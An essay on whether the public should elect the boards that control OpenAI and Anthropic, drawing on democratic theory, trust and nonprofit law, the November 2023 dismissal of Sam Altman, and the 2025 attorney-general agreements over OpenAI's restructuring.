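One repair is to give each person voting power in proportion to how much a decision affects them, a rule Angell and Huseby discuss in *The All Affected Principle*. For an AI board, those effects are hard to estimate. Translators, for example, have more to lose than most people from one release but the same to lose as everyone else from a catastrophe. Angell and Huseby also discuss a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca under which everyone gets equal voting power and spreads it over decisions as they choose, so no one has to measure stakes. This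 would need many other decisions on the same ballot, though, because a person with a vote at only one company has no other decisions to spread their voting power over.

Counting only the most serious interests seems more promising. Several contributors to Fung and Gray's volume take this route, and if the interest is survival, few organisations other than AI developers and nuclear-armed states could threaten it. This narrower claim fits an elected board less well. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, complains that the debate has focused on who may vote and neglected what they should vote on. A director votes on a company's prices, acquisitions and pay as well as on whether it releases a dangerous model, and most outsiders have little at stake in the first three. A power to stop particular releases, like the golden share in *Shared Code*, would match a claim based on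 catastrophic risk more closely than a board seat would.

People can have a say without having a vote. Canada could negotiate with the United States over acid rain caused by American factories, and according to the encyclopedia, a fair and effective system of negotiation would satisfy the principle without giving Canadians a vote in American elections. Fung and Gray list other forms of influence, including speaking at a public meeting, joining a union, and laws that require decision makers to review how their choices affect other people.

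The political theorist Anna Stilz raises a deeper objection in the same volume. She argues that churches, universities and corporations can govern themselves legitimately without being democracies, and that giving outsiders influence can damage a group's ability to run its own affairs. This is convincing for a church, whose decisions fall mostly on its members, but less so for a company whose own staff talk about human extinction. Stilz also points out that a vote is a poor way to protect important interests, because minorities get outvoted and many people in a global electorate would lack the information to vote well. A legal right not to face reckless danger would protect someone whether or not the majority cared. On this view, the world may be owed protection from AI companies without being owed a share in running them. I find no good answer to this objection in Dahl's principle alone.

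### Companies as governments

Another argument starts from power instead of effects. Managers give orders, write rules and punish people who break them, much as governments do. Dahl argued in the 1980s that if democracy is justified in governing a state, it is justified in governing a business too. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and the Belgian sociologist Isabelle Ferreras defended the comparison in a 2016 article, *In Defense of Workplace Democracy*. They answer the usual objection, that shareholders own a firm whereas nobody owns a state, by arguing that shareholders own shares, not the firm, and certainly have no right to rule the people who work there. Ferreras's design would give a company two chambers, one for investors and one for workers, and require a majority in each for major decisions.

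Under this argument, the people with a claim are employees. The philosopher Carol Gould also favours worker management, and Griffin (2025) argues in *Who should control AI?* that employees should elect the boards of AI companies because they understand the technology best and have often exposed wrongdoing. The public is in a different position, because OpenAI can close a user's account but cannot give orders to someone who has never opened one.

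The standard reply is that people can leave a firm far more easily than a country. This reply is weaker than it seems for most workers, because a worker's departure usually hurts the worker more than the employer. OpenAI's staff are an exception. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of them signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within a week. Griffin takes this as evidence that employees hold the company to account. The episode also suggests that they need a formal vote less than most workers do.

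Bystanders cannot opt out, since cancelling a ChatGPT subscription does not protect anyone from AI's effects on the job market. This is the strongest point in the public's favour, but it fits poorly with the comparison between firms and states, which depends on both giving people orders. A chemical plant that poisons a river harms people downstream without governing them. They have a claim to clean water and compensation, but a claim to vote for the plant's directors needs a further argument.

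Defenders of the present arrangement also reply that firms must obey the laws that states make, so citizens can control companies by voting for legislators. Fung and Gray call the hope that governments would discipline corporate power "at best, a frustrated project", and point out that no single government can easily regulate a company that operates in many countries. Recent events in the United States give Fung and Gray some support. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, describes how the White House signed a voluntary safety accord with the leading developers in September 2026, after President Trump had threatened them with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a joint standards body modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. Austin argues that the brokers' body works because a federal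 agency supervises it, and that the AI version would have no such supervisor.

### Humanity as the beneficiary

OpenAI's founders promised in 2015 to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and Anthropic's trust exists for humanity's long-term benefit. It is therefore reasonable to ask why the public has no vote on who governs these bodies.

Beneficiaries do not normally choose their trustees. The person who sets up a trust names the first trustees and usually sets the rules for replacing them. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, gives beneficiaries a role only when the trust document names no successor. In a private trust, the main beneficiaries can then fill a vacancy if they all agree. In a charitable trust, that role goes first to any charities the document names as recipients, and then to a court. The people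 a charity helps, such as those who sleep in a homeless shelter, have no right to elect its board.

There are good reasons why beneficiaries don't usually choose their trustees. People often create trusts because the beneficiaries are too young, too numerous or not yet born, and all three apply to humanity. But private beneficiaries can at least sue a trustee who betrays them, and the public generally has no such right against either controlling body. Being a beneficiary is therefore a much better argument for stronger enforcement of the boards' duties than for an election.

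The comparison with ordinary charities fails in one respect. A shelter's guests can turn down a bed and be no worse off than if the shelter had never opened, but the public cannot turn down the risks of advanced AI, even if the company creating those risks means to help. The public's complaint is therefore closer to the one that critics make about large foundations.

### The power of foundations

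Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, argued in *Just Giving* (2018) that a big private foundation is a form of power that democracies should distrust. It has no customers who might leave and no voters who might remove its directors. Its donor's wishes can bind it for generations, and because the gift reduces the donor's taxes, the public partly funds it.

*Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, a chapter by Reich and fellow political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings, applies the all-affected principle to this kind of giving, using the Gates Foundation's work on AIDS in Botswana as an example. According to Fung and Gray's summary, about $100 million went into treatment and care, and deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but over the same period infant mortality rose and deaths of mothers rose sharply. Some critics blame the foundation, whose AIDS programmes paid far above the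 usual rates and may have drawn doctors and nurses away from basic care. The timing alone does not prove that the programmes were responsible, but the people of Botswana had little chance to raise the problem with those deciding how to spend the money.

Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue that even a foundation that only did good would be treating people as less than equals if it decided what was good for them. They also answer the objection that people can influence foundations by voting for the politicians who regulate them. That might be enough in a just world, but a foundation's beneficiaries often live in other countries and have no vote where it is regulated. This applies to the OpenAI Foundation, because only voters in California and Delaware elect the attorneys general who oversee it.

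Reich himself offers some of the best defences of independent philanthropy. He thinks foundations can earn their place in a democracy by paying for things that majorities neglect and backing long, risky experiments that politicians and companies avoid because they need quicker results. An elected board would probably have less freedom to do this. The defence works well for the OpenAI Foundation's grants, because funding an eccentric research programme imposes nothing on people who dislike it. It works less well for the foundation's control of OpenAI Group, because a company that releases a powerful model imposes its effects on people who object.

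Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue that the people a foundation sets out to help should have influence, but they do not go as far as calling for a right to elect its directors. OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission recommended regular feedback channels, which would partly provide that influence if the Foundation had to respond to what it heard.

### Does supplying the training data earn a vote?

Developers trained their models on enormous amounts of writing, pictures and computer code, most of it by people they never asked for permission. Those people might claim a share of the money, control, or both.

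The case for payment is stronger. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on books the company had bought lawfully was fair use, a legal exception that requires no permission or payment. So far, the legal case for payment has been stronger where a company took identifiable works unlawfully than for the broader idea that everyone who ever wrote online is owed something. A moral objection to the broader idea is that every writer learns from earlier writers without paying them. Its supporters can answer that no human writer learns from millions of authors at once and then sells a substitute for their work.

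Contributing to something does not usually bring a right to run it. A company pays its suppliers, for example, but they do not elect its directors. The best argument for giving contributors control comes from the political philosopher Laura Valentini, who lived in Britain at the time of the Brexit referendum but could not vote because she was not a citizen. As Fung and Gray report, she thinks she was entitled to some influence because she was helping to sustain the country's shared institutions, not merely because the result affected her. Her chapter, *Who Should Decide?* (2024), argues that no single principle can settle every such case.

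Her reasoning applies to people taking part in a continuing joint arrangement. Someone who posted a recipe online in 2009 has no such relationship with OpenAI. Users whose conversations help to train new models come closer, though they can generally opt out or move to a competitor. A vote based on contribution would also unfairly favour people who have written a great deal online, mostly in a few widely used languages, over people who have written nothing but face the same risks.

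### Whether legislatures already have the mandate

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, argues against calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Two of his five objections bear directly on these boards. The first is that the demand for participation rests on weak grounds, because decisions about AI do not generally need the kind of democratic justification that a government needs for its use of power. The second is that participation would duplicate what exists, since democracies already have legislatures, agencies and courts with the authority to govern AI. He also objects that participation takes a lot of time and money and so creates injustices of its own, that it can be morally short-sighted, and that it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it.

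An elected director's mandate could also conflict with a legislature's. If Congress permitted a product but a director elected by the world's users voted to block it, both could claim to speak for the public. Congress at least has a settled electorate and the power to bind every company, while the director would have one vote on the board controlling one of them.

The usual response is that Congress has not used its authority. Himmelreich would improve the failing institutions, and he ends by calling for more democratic agencies and executive bodies instead of wider participation. For Americans this is hard to fault in principle, even if it is slow. It offers less to everyone else. People in Kenya or Peru have no vote for Congress, and their own governments have little power over a company in San Francisco, so existing legislatures do least to answer their claim to a say in these boards.

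### Customers and voters

A year after the *60 Minutes* interview, Bolt (2026) returned to Amodei's answer on the conservative website Townhall. *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* argues that it is fine that nobody elected him, because voters should not decide the future of a technology and the market already gives people a choice. The argument has some merit. Nobody voted on the car or the web, and a majority with a veto over inventions could stop other people using things they want. Customers can also leave at any time, without waiting for an election.

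Electing a few directors would not mean voting on each invention, however, and customers' choices also have limits. Daly (2026) observes in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* that people can be quite free to choose among the options on a screen but have very little influence over who decides which options appear. Spending power is also unequal. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses in late 2025, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. When a business replaces its clerks with Claude, the clerks cannot object by withholding a purchase, because the business is the customer.

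### What the polls ask

Opinion polls can show whether the public wants a right, but they cannot establish one. Austin cites two American polls from 2026. In a *Wall Street Journal* poll, 57% favoured immediate federal regulation of AI, and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That phrase is the only wording Austin quotes from either questionnaire, and it matters because people often support a safety measure until the question mentions a drawback.

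None of these figures concerns who should choose a company's directors. People who want federal regulation want the government to act, as Himmelreich recommends, and someone can support independent standards and still be content for OpenAI's board to keep choosing its own members. To find out whether Americans want a vote, a pollster would have to describe how directors are chosen now and offer the alternatives separately: a director elected by the public, one appointed by the government, and stricter laws with the boards left as they are.

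## Would a board answerable to the public make better decisions?

People might benefit from electing a board even if they have no right to do so. Elections might stop directors from neglecting their mission, or they might replace capable directors with popular ones. Knowing what goes wrong when nobody outside a board can remove its members helps in judging which is more likely.

In an ordinary company, stockholders who dislike the directors can vote against them or sell to a buyer who will replace them. The directors of a self-perpetuating board face neither threat. The law professor Evelyn Brody pointed out in *Agents Without Principals* that a nonprofit without shareholders can become inefficient, or can spend money on activities its supporters would refuse to fund if they could see them. The waste might cost more than the profits owners would have taken. At OpenAI the bigger worry is a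 misjudged risk, but accountability is similarly weak, because the directors could be wrong for years and keep reappointing one another.

### Why nonprofits exist and who watches them

*Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (Hansmann, 1981) explains why people trust nonprofits even if nobody can remove their directors. Hansmann imagines a firm that promises to deliver 100 pounds of dried milk to hungry children in Africa for $10. The customer never meets the children, so the owners could send less milk and keep the difference. Hansmann calls this problem "contract failure" and also finds it in nursing homes, where patients may be too ill to judge their care, and in listener-supported radio, where no listener can tell whether a donation paid for more programmes. A nonprofit may not distribute profits to the people who control it, so its managers have less to gain by cheating.

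Ira Ellman's *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* calls this account seriously flawed because it treats donors and customers alike, although only customers receive the service. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) also challenges it, finding that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than other firms.

Even if Hansmann is right, the ban on distributing profits does little to reduce AI risk. It stops a director of the OpenAI Foundation from pocketing the company's earnings, but an honest director could still approve a dangerous release because it would raise the value of the Foundation's 26% stake, which could then pay for more grants.

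Hansmann also found that enforcement of the rules was weak. Most state attorneys general assigned few or no staff to nonprofits. The federal tax authority exists to raise revenue, and its main penalty, revoking a charity's tax exemption, often hurts the people the charity serves. Between 1969 and 1974 it audited about 9,000 of the 80,000 public charities that filed returns. Courts generally refused to let donors or beneficiaries sue. Hansmann wanted to give that right to an organisation's "patrons", meaning its donors and customers.

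OpenAI gets far more official attention than the charities Hansmann had in mind, as the 2025 agreements with California and Delaware show. He also thought the public had almost no stake in whether private foundations were run honestly, because it had not given them money. That reasoning does not apply to a foundation that controls an AI developer, because the developer's risks also fall on people who never gave the foundation money.

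Anthropic's trust has a similar weakness. The company and some long-standing stockholders can take it to court. However, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, observes that stockholders might sue trustees who harmed the company but would be unlikely to sue trustees who let it pursue an unsafe but profitable strategy.

### Would voting members be better watchdogs?

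An obvious remedy is to give outsiders a vote. Nearly every American state lets a nonprofit's founders choose between having voting members and having a board that picks its own successors. Most charities choose the self-selecting board. In *Dismembering Civil Society*, Brakman Reiser (2003) argues that this is often sensible, because members supervise poorly and cost money. Someone must keep the membership list up to date, call meetings and get enough people to attend.

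Her explanation starts with the individual member. One vote rarely decides an election and voting well takes hours of reading, so it is rational to leave the work to others. If most members do this, the work doesn't get done. Members also rely on the directors for much of their information, including about the directors' own mistakes. Both problems would be worse in an election for an AI company's board, because one vote among millions counts for less than one in a theatre society, and a safety evaluation is harder to follow than a season's programme.

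Members do have one advantage over directors, in that Brakman Reiser thinks they may be unusually well placed to notice when a nonprofit drifts from its purpose, if they get the information and read it. Directors help to shape that purpose over time, so they may not notice the drift, and a director who does must accuse colleagues. Members usually joined because they cared about the original purpose, and they are less exposed to whatever is pulling the board away from it.

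Two economists, Avner Ben-Ner and Theresa Van Hoomissen, tried to solve the problem of voter apathy. Under their plan, stakeholders would receive votes in proportion to the money or time they had given, and could sue directors or recall the board. If too few stakeholders took part, a state office would cast votes in their place. Applied to an AI company, the plan would give most votes to the largest contributors, and if turnout were low, the government would choose the board.

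Brakman Reiser's own case for internal democracy is based on its effects on members rather than on boards. She argues that people who run a club or charity together learn to argue, compromise and organise, and take those habits into politics. She cites the political scientist Robert Putnam, who found that new regional governments in Italy worked better in places with a long history of such groups. Even so, she thinks a law requiring every nonprofit to have voting members would be draconian. Her argument offers little support for a mass ballot at OpenAI or Anthropic, because voting online every few years teaches hardly any of these skills.

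### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's first major boardroom crisis shows how far an unelected board can rely on its legal powers under pressure. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board also removed Greg Brockman, the president, as its chair, and he resigned the same day. According to Brockman, the technology chief, Mira Murati, was the only senior manager who had known beforehand.

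By 18 November, according to Fan and Nguyen, there were reports that the board wanted both men back under pressure from investors and employees. On 19 November the board instead brought in Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new laboratory. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to join them unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. (Griffin's total of more than 700 signatures presumably includes people who signed later.) Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, with Adam D'Angelo the only member remaining from the old one.

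The employees could threaten to leave because Microsoft had assured them of jobs, and they also had a lot of money at stake. According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. Three months later, with Altman back, employees could sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year. Microsoft could also put pressure on the board because OpenAI relied on its servers. Altman had told an interviewer that the work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to them.

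The nonprofit existed to benefit humanity, but the public had nothing comparable to withhold. Members of the public had no shares, no jobs at the company to quit and no vote, so no board member could claim to speak for them as their elected representative.

The OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about AI safety. Helen Toner, a director who voted for it, has said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Whatever the motive, the board had undisputed legal power to dismiss its chief executive but could not make the dismissal last a week.

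### Would elected directors have held out?

OpenAI's employees wrote to the board that it lacked the competence to oversee the company, demanded that it resign and suggested two replacements. The directors, whom nobody outside the board had chosen, could say little in reply except that the bylaws supported them. Elected directors would have had a better answer, which is that only voters could replace them. If the rules had also required an election to fill a vacancy, the directors could not have given up their seats in a deal to end the crisis.

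Elected directors might also have prepared better for removing Sam Altman in 2023. People who have to win votes learn to build support before a conflict and explain themselves during it. OpenAI's board told almost nobody in management beforehand, and its brief public explanation persuaded few of the people whose support it needed.

But a mandate would not have supplied engineers or servers. A board can accept losing a few employees, but if almost all the staff had left for Microsoft at once, the elected directors would have controlled a largely empty company. The same people would have built similar systems for a corporation with no duty to humanity. By holding out, the directors could have defeated the mission they meant to protect.

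Voters might not have supported the directors either. ChatGPT had signed up more than 100 million users within two months of its launch. If those users had been the voters, most would probably have wanted the product to keep working and known Altman's name but no other director's. Directors worried about re-election might have given in sooner or never dismissed him.

Elections would probably have changed the board that followed the crisis more than the outcome of the crisis itself. Altman would most likely still have returned. But if only voters could fill certain seats, some of the directors who had questioned his candour could still have been on the board in December, asking the same questions. That would have been a real gain in supervision, though well short of the hope that a public director could stop a reckless company.

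### How profit pressure reaches a mission board

The 2025 chapter connects the crisis to "amoral drift", the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company because it plans to profit by polluting. A stockholder who hates pollution may sell anyway, since a few shares will not decide whether the bid succeeds. If enough stockholders reason this way, it succeeds. Directors expect this, so they start polluting first to keep control. Many also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise profit.

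The defences Hart and Zingales suggested, including shares with unequal votes and a board like that of a charitable foundation, all take power away from stockholders. OpenAI and Anthropic built versions of these defences, but the chapter argues that the greater danger comes from "superstakeholders" than from stockholders. Superstakeholders are employees and suppliers who own a stake in the company's future profits and whom it cannot do without.

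Workers and suppliers ordinarily favour caution because, if a risky strategy fails, workers lose their jobs and suppliers may not get paid. Equity makes them more willing to take risks by giving them a share of a huge success. AI engineers also lose little from failure because other companies want to hire them. Start-ups pay in equity because they lack the cash to pay scarce people and suppliers in full.

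The chapter's account of what happened inside OpenAI is, by its own admission, speculative. The same facts would also fit if the employees trusted Altman and were angry at directors who would not explain themselves, in which case many would have signed the letter without owning any shares. The theory explains who had leverage more convincingly than it explains why they used it.

The chapter discusses private companies with few stockholders, so its analysis fits Anthropic less well now that the company is listed on the stock market. A takeover remains unlikely because the trust and the founders still decide who sits on the board. But employees can now see the value of their shares change every trading day, which may add to the pressure.

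Companies could tie part of employees' pay to safety, for example by giving them more shares after three years if the company had met its safety goals and avoided accidents. But a board that had itself drifted from the mission could set easy goals, and some harms might appear only decades later. An outside referee, such as Anthropic's trust, might therefore be more trustworthy than the board in measuring safety. Companies could also issue cheap debt that turns into stock if the founders abandon the mission, diluting the shares of everyone who had pushed them to do so, but few investors would buy it.

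Public directors could be useful in deciding whether staff have earned a safety bonus, because someone without equity should make that decision. But they would not reduce a company's dependence on its engineers and suppliers of computing power. The paper concludes that citizens who believe AI poses serious threats should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

The chapter also cites studies by Hansmann and Steen Thomsen of companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe. The studies suggest that these companies protect their missions better when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers, and that they do well when those directors think of themselves as owners. OpenAI's overlapping boards leave little distance between directors and managers. The chapter expresses doubt that Anthropic's trustees, who serve one-year terms, will come to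 think like owners. Elected directors who had to campaign every year or two might also struggle to think that way.

### Expertise under a lay board

The first objection in most discussions of an elected AI board is that voters would choose people who cannot judge the evidence. Judging whether a model is safe to release means interpreting test results that even specialists dispute. Candidates who understand those results may campaign badly and lose to famous candidates who don't.

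Lay boards deal with technical subjects by appointing specialist committees. Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee, which OpenAI already has. Under an elected board, such a committee could estimate how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon. The directors would then decide how much of that risk was worth accepting, a question on which a virologist has no more authority than a nurse or a bus driver.

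In practice the two jobs overlap, because whoever writes the estimate chooses which dangers to test for and how to describe the uncertainty, and can make one decision look inevitable. Lay directors would depend on the committee much as the members Brakman Reiser describes depend on their directors. The lay directors would need their own budget for outside advisers and enough time to question what they read.

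The present boards rely on specialists too. OpenAI chose two bankers as directors in July 2026, and Anthropic's trust chose the co-founder of Netflix. They are able people, but banking experience does not teach anyone to read a safety evaluation. A fair comparison would be between generalists chosen by insiders and generalists chosen by voters. Insiders are probably better at finding people who prepare for meetings and understand company accounts, but they have no obvious advantage in finding people who will say no to them.

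The boards' conduct when something goes wrong would be the best evidence for or against the present arrangement, but outsiders see little of it. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that a company's governance is hard to judge because the law requires so little disclosure. Kevin Frazier told him that he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that decisions about releasing a dangerous model go to the board. When a company delays a release or discloses a security failure, the public hears what its executives decided but rarely learns whether a director pushed for it. Defenders of expert boards therefore have trouble pointing to good decisions those boards made, and an elected board under the same disclosure rules would be just as hard to judge.

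### What voters might do to the mission

Voters may also want something other than caution. New AI products bring benefits now, while much of the danger would fall on people in other countries or later generations, who may have no vote. The American polls from 2026 suggest that voters do want caution, since large majorities supported independent standards and a pause. But people can tell a pollster that AI should slow down and still object when a better chatbot is delayed by six months. The result would depend partly on who can vote, because users paying for the product have more reason to want speed than citizens who don't use it.

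This is a serious objection, but boards already face pressure with the same bias from employees with shares and investors waiting for a return, who gain far more from a fast release than an ordinary voter does. Even if elected directors were somewhat too keen on cheap products, they could still be more cautious than the people who now press hardest on the board.

A related worry is that majorities change while a mission is supposed to stay fixed. Protecting a purpose from passing opinion is a good reason to have a self-perpetuating board, as long as the board itself is stable. OpenAI's was not, and the company's approach and its directors both changed without any involvement from voters. OpenAI said in its 2015 certificate of incorporation that it would seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable", and within a decade it was selling access to leading models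 that it kept closed. After the 2023 crisis, directors mostly from the top of government and the technology industry replaced the ones most focused on safety.

Elected directors would still have a legal duty to the mission, whatever they had promised in a campaign. That duty is a weak restraint when the mission is as broad as benefiting humanity, since a candidate who wants faster releases and a candidate who wants a halt can both claim to serve it. A board with only some elected members might be more stable. Hansmann notes that alumni often elect some of a university's trustees while the board chooses the rest.

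Elections could also bring party politics onto the board. Candidates might run on immigration or abortion, or to please a president, and directors might vote with the next campaign in mind. Politics can already reach OpenAI's nonprofit through the elected attorneys general. Brakman Reiser warns that an attorney general could use a charge of mission drift for political gain, for instance to weaken a business council that opposes conserving a historic neighbourhood. But an attorney general has to persuade a judge, so politics would have more power on the board, where partisan directors could simply vote.

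Some decisions have to be quick or secret, such as what to do about stolen model files or a flaw that hackers could exploit. Electing directors every few years would not slow these decisions, since the directors would still make them. Elected people can also keep secrets, as members of Congress do when they handle classified intelligence. The bigger problem is that voters cannot reward or punish a decision they never hear about. Publishing an account once the danger had passed would help, though the directors responsible might have left by then. Secrecy can hurt unelected boards too. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors hid their plan to remove Sam Altman from almost everyone whose support they were about to need.

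### Claims that other institutions can test

Several of these disagreements concern matters of fact, and other organisations have held elections or put outsiders on their boards for long enough to provide evidence:

- Brakman Reiser predicts that most members will not vote and that few will study the candidates. Turnout in elections among internet users and charity members can test the prediction.
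- Critics expect voters to choose celebrities or party loyalists over competent people. Hospitals and broadcasters with elected boards have records of who stood, who won and whether board meetings became more partisan.
- Defenders of self-perpetuating boards believe that elections would pull an organisation away from its purpose. Membership charities can show whether contested elections did so.
- Supporters of public directors expect a few outsiders to change what a board does. Studies of pension funds and of companies with employee-elected directors can measure how much.
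- The case for a lay board with expert advisers assumes that ordinary people can weigh technical evidence. Assemblies whose members organisers drew by lot have had to do this on difficult subjects.

None of these institutions closely resembles OpenAI in November 2023, because few hospitals or charities could lose almost all their staff to one rival in a weekend. Their elections also cannot show whether voters would accept a slower or more expensive product to avoid a small chance of a global catastrophe.

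## How does the law represent the public now, and would it allow a public vote?

Under American law, the state attorney general represents the public in its dealings with charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Only the voters of Delaware, a state of about one million people, elect this officer.

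### Why one officer sues for everyone

Courts generally let people sue only over harm they have suffered themselves. Someone who thinks that the OpenAI Foundation has neglected its mission has the same complaint as the rest of the public, so a court would usually dismiss the case. If anyone could sue a charity, it might spend its donations on lawyers. The law therefore relies on the attorney general to enforce a charity's mission and lets only a few others sue: the charity's directors, its voting members if it has any, and sometimes people with a special interest, such as the residents of a retirement home that the trustees plan to close. California's attorney general can also authorise a private person to sue on the state's behalf. Everyone else can ask the attorney general to investigate.

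Delaware's attorney general has authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because OpenAI incorporated there. California's attorney general has authority over it under the state's charity supervision act (Government Code, section 12580 onwards), which also covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California. Voters in both states elect their attorney general every four years, most recently in November 2026.

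### How the 2025 agreements came about

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which its nonprofit would have given up control of the business and concentrated on health care, education and science. Several coalitions asked the attorneys general to intervene. One of them, made up of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, petitioned California in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the group of "serious misconceptions".

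The same month, Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, published an open letter to both attorneys general. The signatories included Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, the economists who developed the theory of amoral drift. The coalition asked the attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control and to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision. It also wanted most directors to have no personal stake in the business, and the board to have its own staff and budget. It did not ask for public elections.

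In May 2025 OpenAI changed course and said that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings attributes the change to prompting from her office and from Rob Bonta, then her counterpart in California. Her review lasted more than a year, and she hired outside lawyers and an investment bank for it.

### What the agreements require of the boards

Paragraph 2 of the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) ties the Foundation's power to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors to a special class of shares called Class N. Only the Foundation's own board can decide to give those shares up. The Sanders bill's levy applies to every class of stock, so it would apparently give the government half of that power.

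Paragraph 7 requires OpenAI Group to get the Foundation's written approval before it issues more Class N shares, creates most other kinds of stock whose holders vote for directors, changes its mission or sells itself.

The Foundation is not the only stockholder with a say in removing directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the company's charter also lets stockholders with two-thirds of the votes remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% stake against a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it. That proportion will fall if new stock dilutes the Foundation's stake.

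*Independence.* Paragraph 15 requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, meaning they do not work for the company and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who meets that test. The coalition thought outside business ties could bias some directors OpenAI already called independent.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the two boards were virtually identical at the restructuring, except for Zico Kolter. Paragraph 14 gave OpenAI a year to have at least one more director serve only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 appears to meet Delaware's version, which asks for two such directors including Kolter. California's version refers to a "current" director, which would exclude Christiano if it means someone who was already on the board in October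 2025.

Under paragraph 9, a contract supports the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release by giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. OpenAI must send the contract to the attorney general but does not have to publish it. The coalition asked OpenAI to publish a September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers in more detail. Paragraph 8 requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns, on safety and security matters.

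The committee's chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group and has no vote on its board, but paragraph 10 lets him attend all meetings of the board and its committees and receive everything the directors regularly receive. The same arrangement could give the public an observer without changing who controls the company.

*Notice and meetings.* OpenAI must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the Foundation's Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to study such a change and bill the Foundation. Foundation directors must be available to meet the office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. These clauses give the attorney general information and time but no veto, so an attorney general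 who objected would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

Disputes over the agreement go to the state court in San Francisco. The agreement has no end date, but the two sides can cancel it by written consent, so a future attorney general could release OpenAI from it without anyone else's approval. Directors who sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company must take yearly training on their duties to the mission. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide this training, although the Foundation is supposed to supervise the company.

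None of the 28 paragraphs changes how the Foundation's directors choose their successors.

### How much control this gives voters

The attorneys general have shown that elected officials can change how a controlling body works. Without their intervention, the Foundation would probably have become a large charity with a minority stake and no say over the company. The coalition still thought the restructuring was contrary to OpenAI's mission, but called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal. It also argued that the attorneys general can in principle intervene if the Foundation appoints company directors who undermine the mission, or if the safety committee allows the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

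This gives voters only very indirect control, though. An attorney general cannot appoint a director and can act only on a legal breach, not whenever voters dislike a decision. Voters also choose attorneys general mainly on other issues, such as crime and consumer protection. California and Delaware together have about 40 million people, roughly half of one percent of the beneficiaries.

The officers also have other interests to protect. According to California's memorandum, OpenAI brings the state thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits. The memorandum's first paragraph commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in California, a term that a representative of all humanity would not have bargained over. Forcing OpenAI to slow down might serve humanity's needs but reduce California's tax revenue. Nothing suggests that these interests weakened the 2025 terms.

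Both attorneys general also have less leverage than they did in 2025, when OpenAI wanted them to promise not to object and they could ask for a lot in return. Now they mostly have to find and prove a breach, perhaps after the company has already released the model in question. The coalition wanted them to require written reasons for the safety committee's decisions, recorded when the decisions were made, so that there would be evidence to examine. Their resources are also limited. Delaware could pay for one long review, but supervising a leading AI developer every month takes technical staff that charity regulators rarely have, and California's right to bill the Foundation covers only the changes on its notice list.

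Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had urged the two attorneys general to reject a plan that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. Weissman's remark overlooks the dismissal of Sam Altman, but that lasted only five days, so it is weak evidence that the nonprofit has control.

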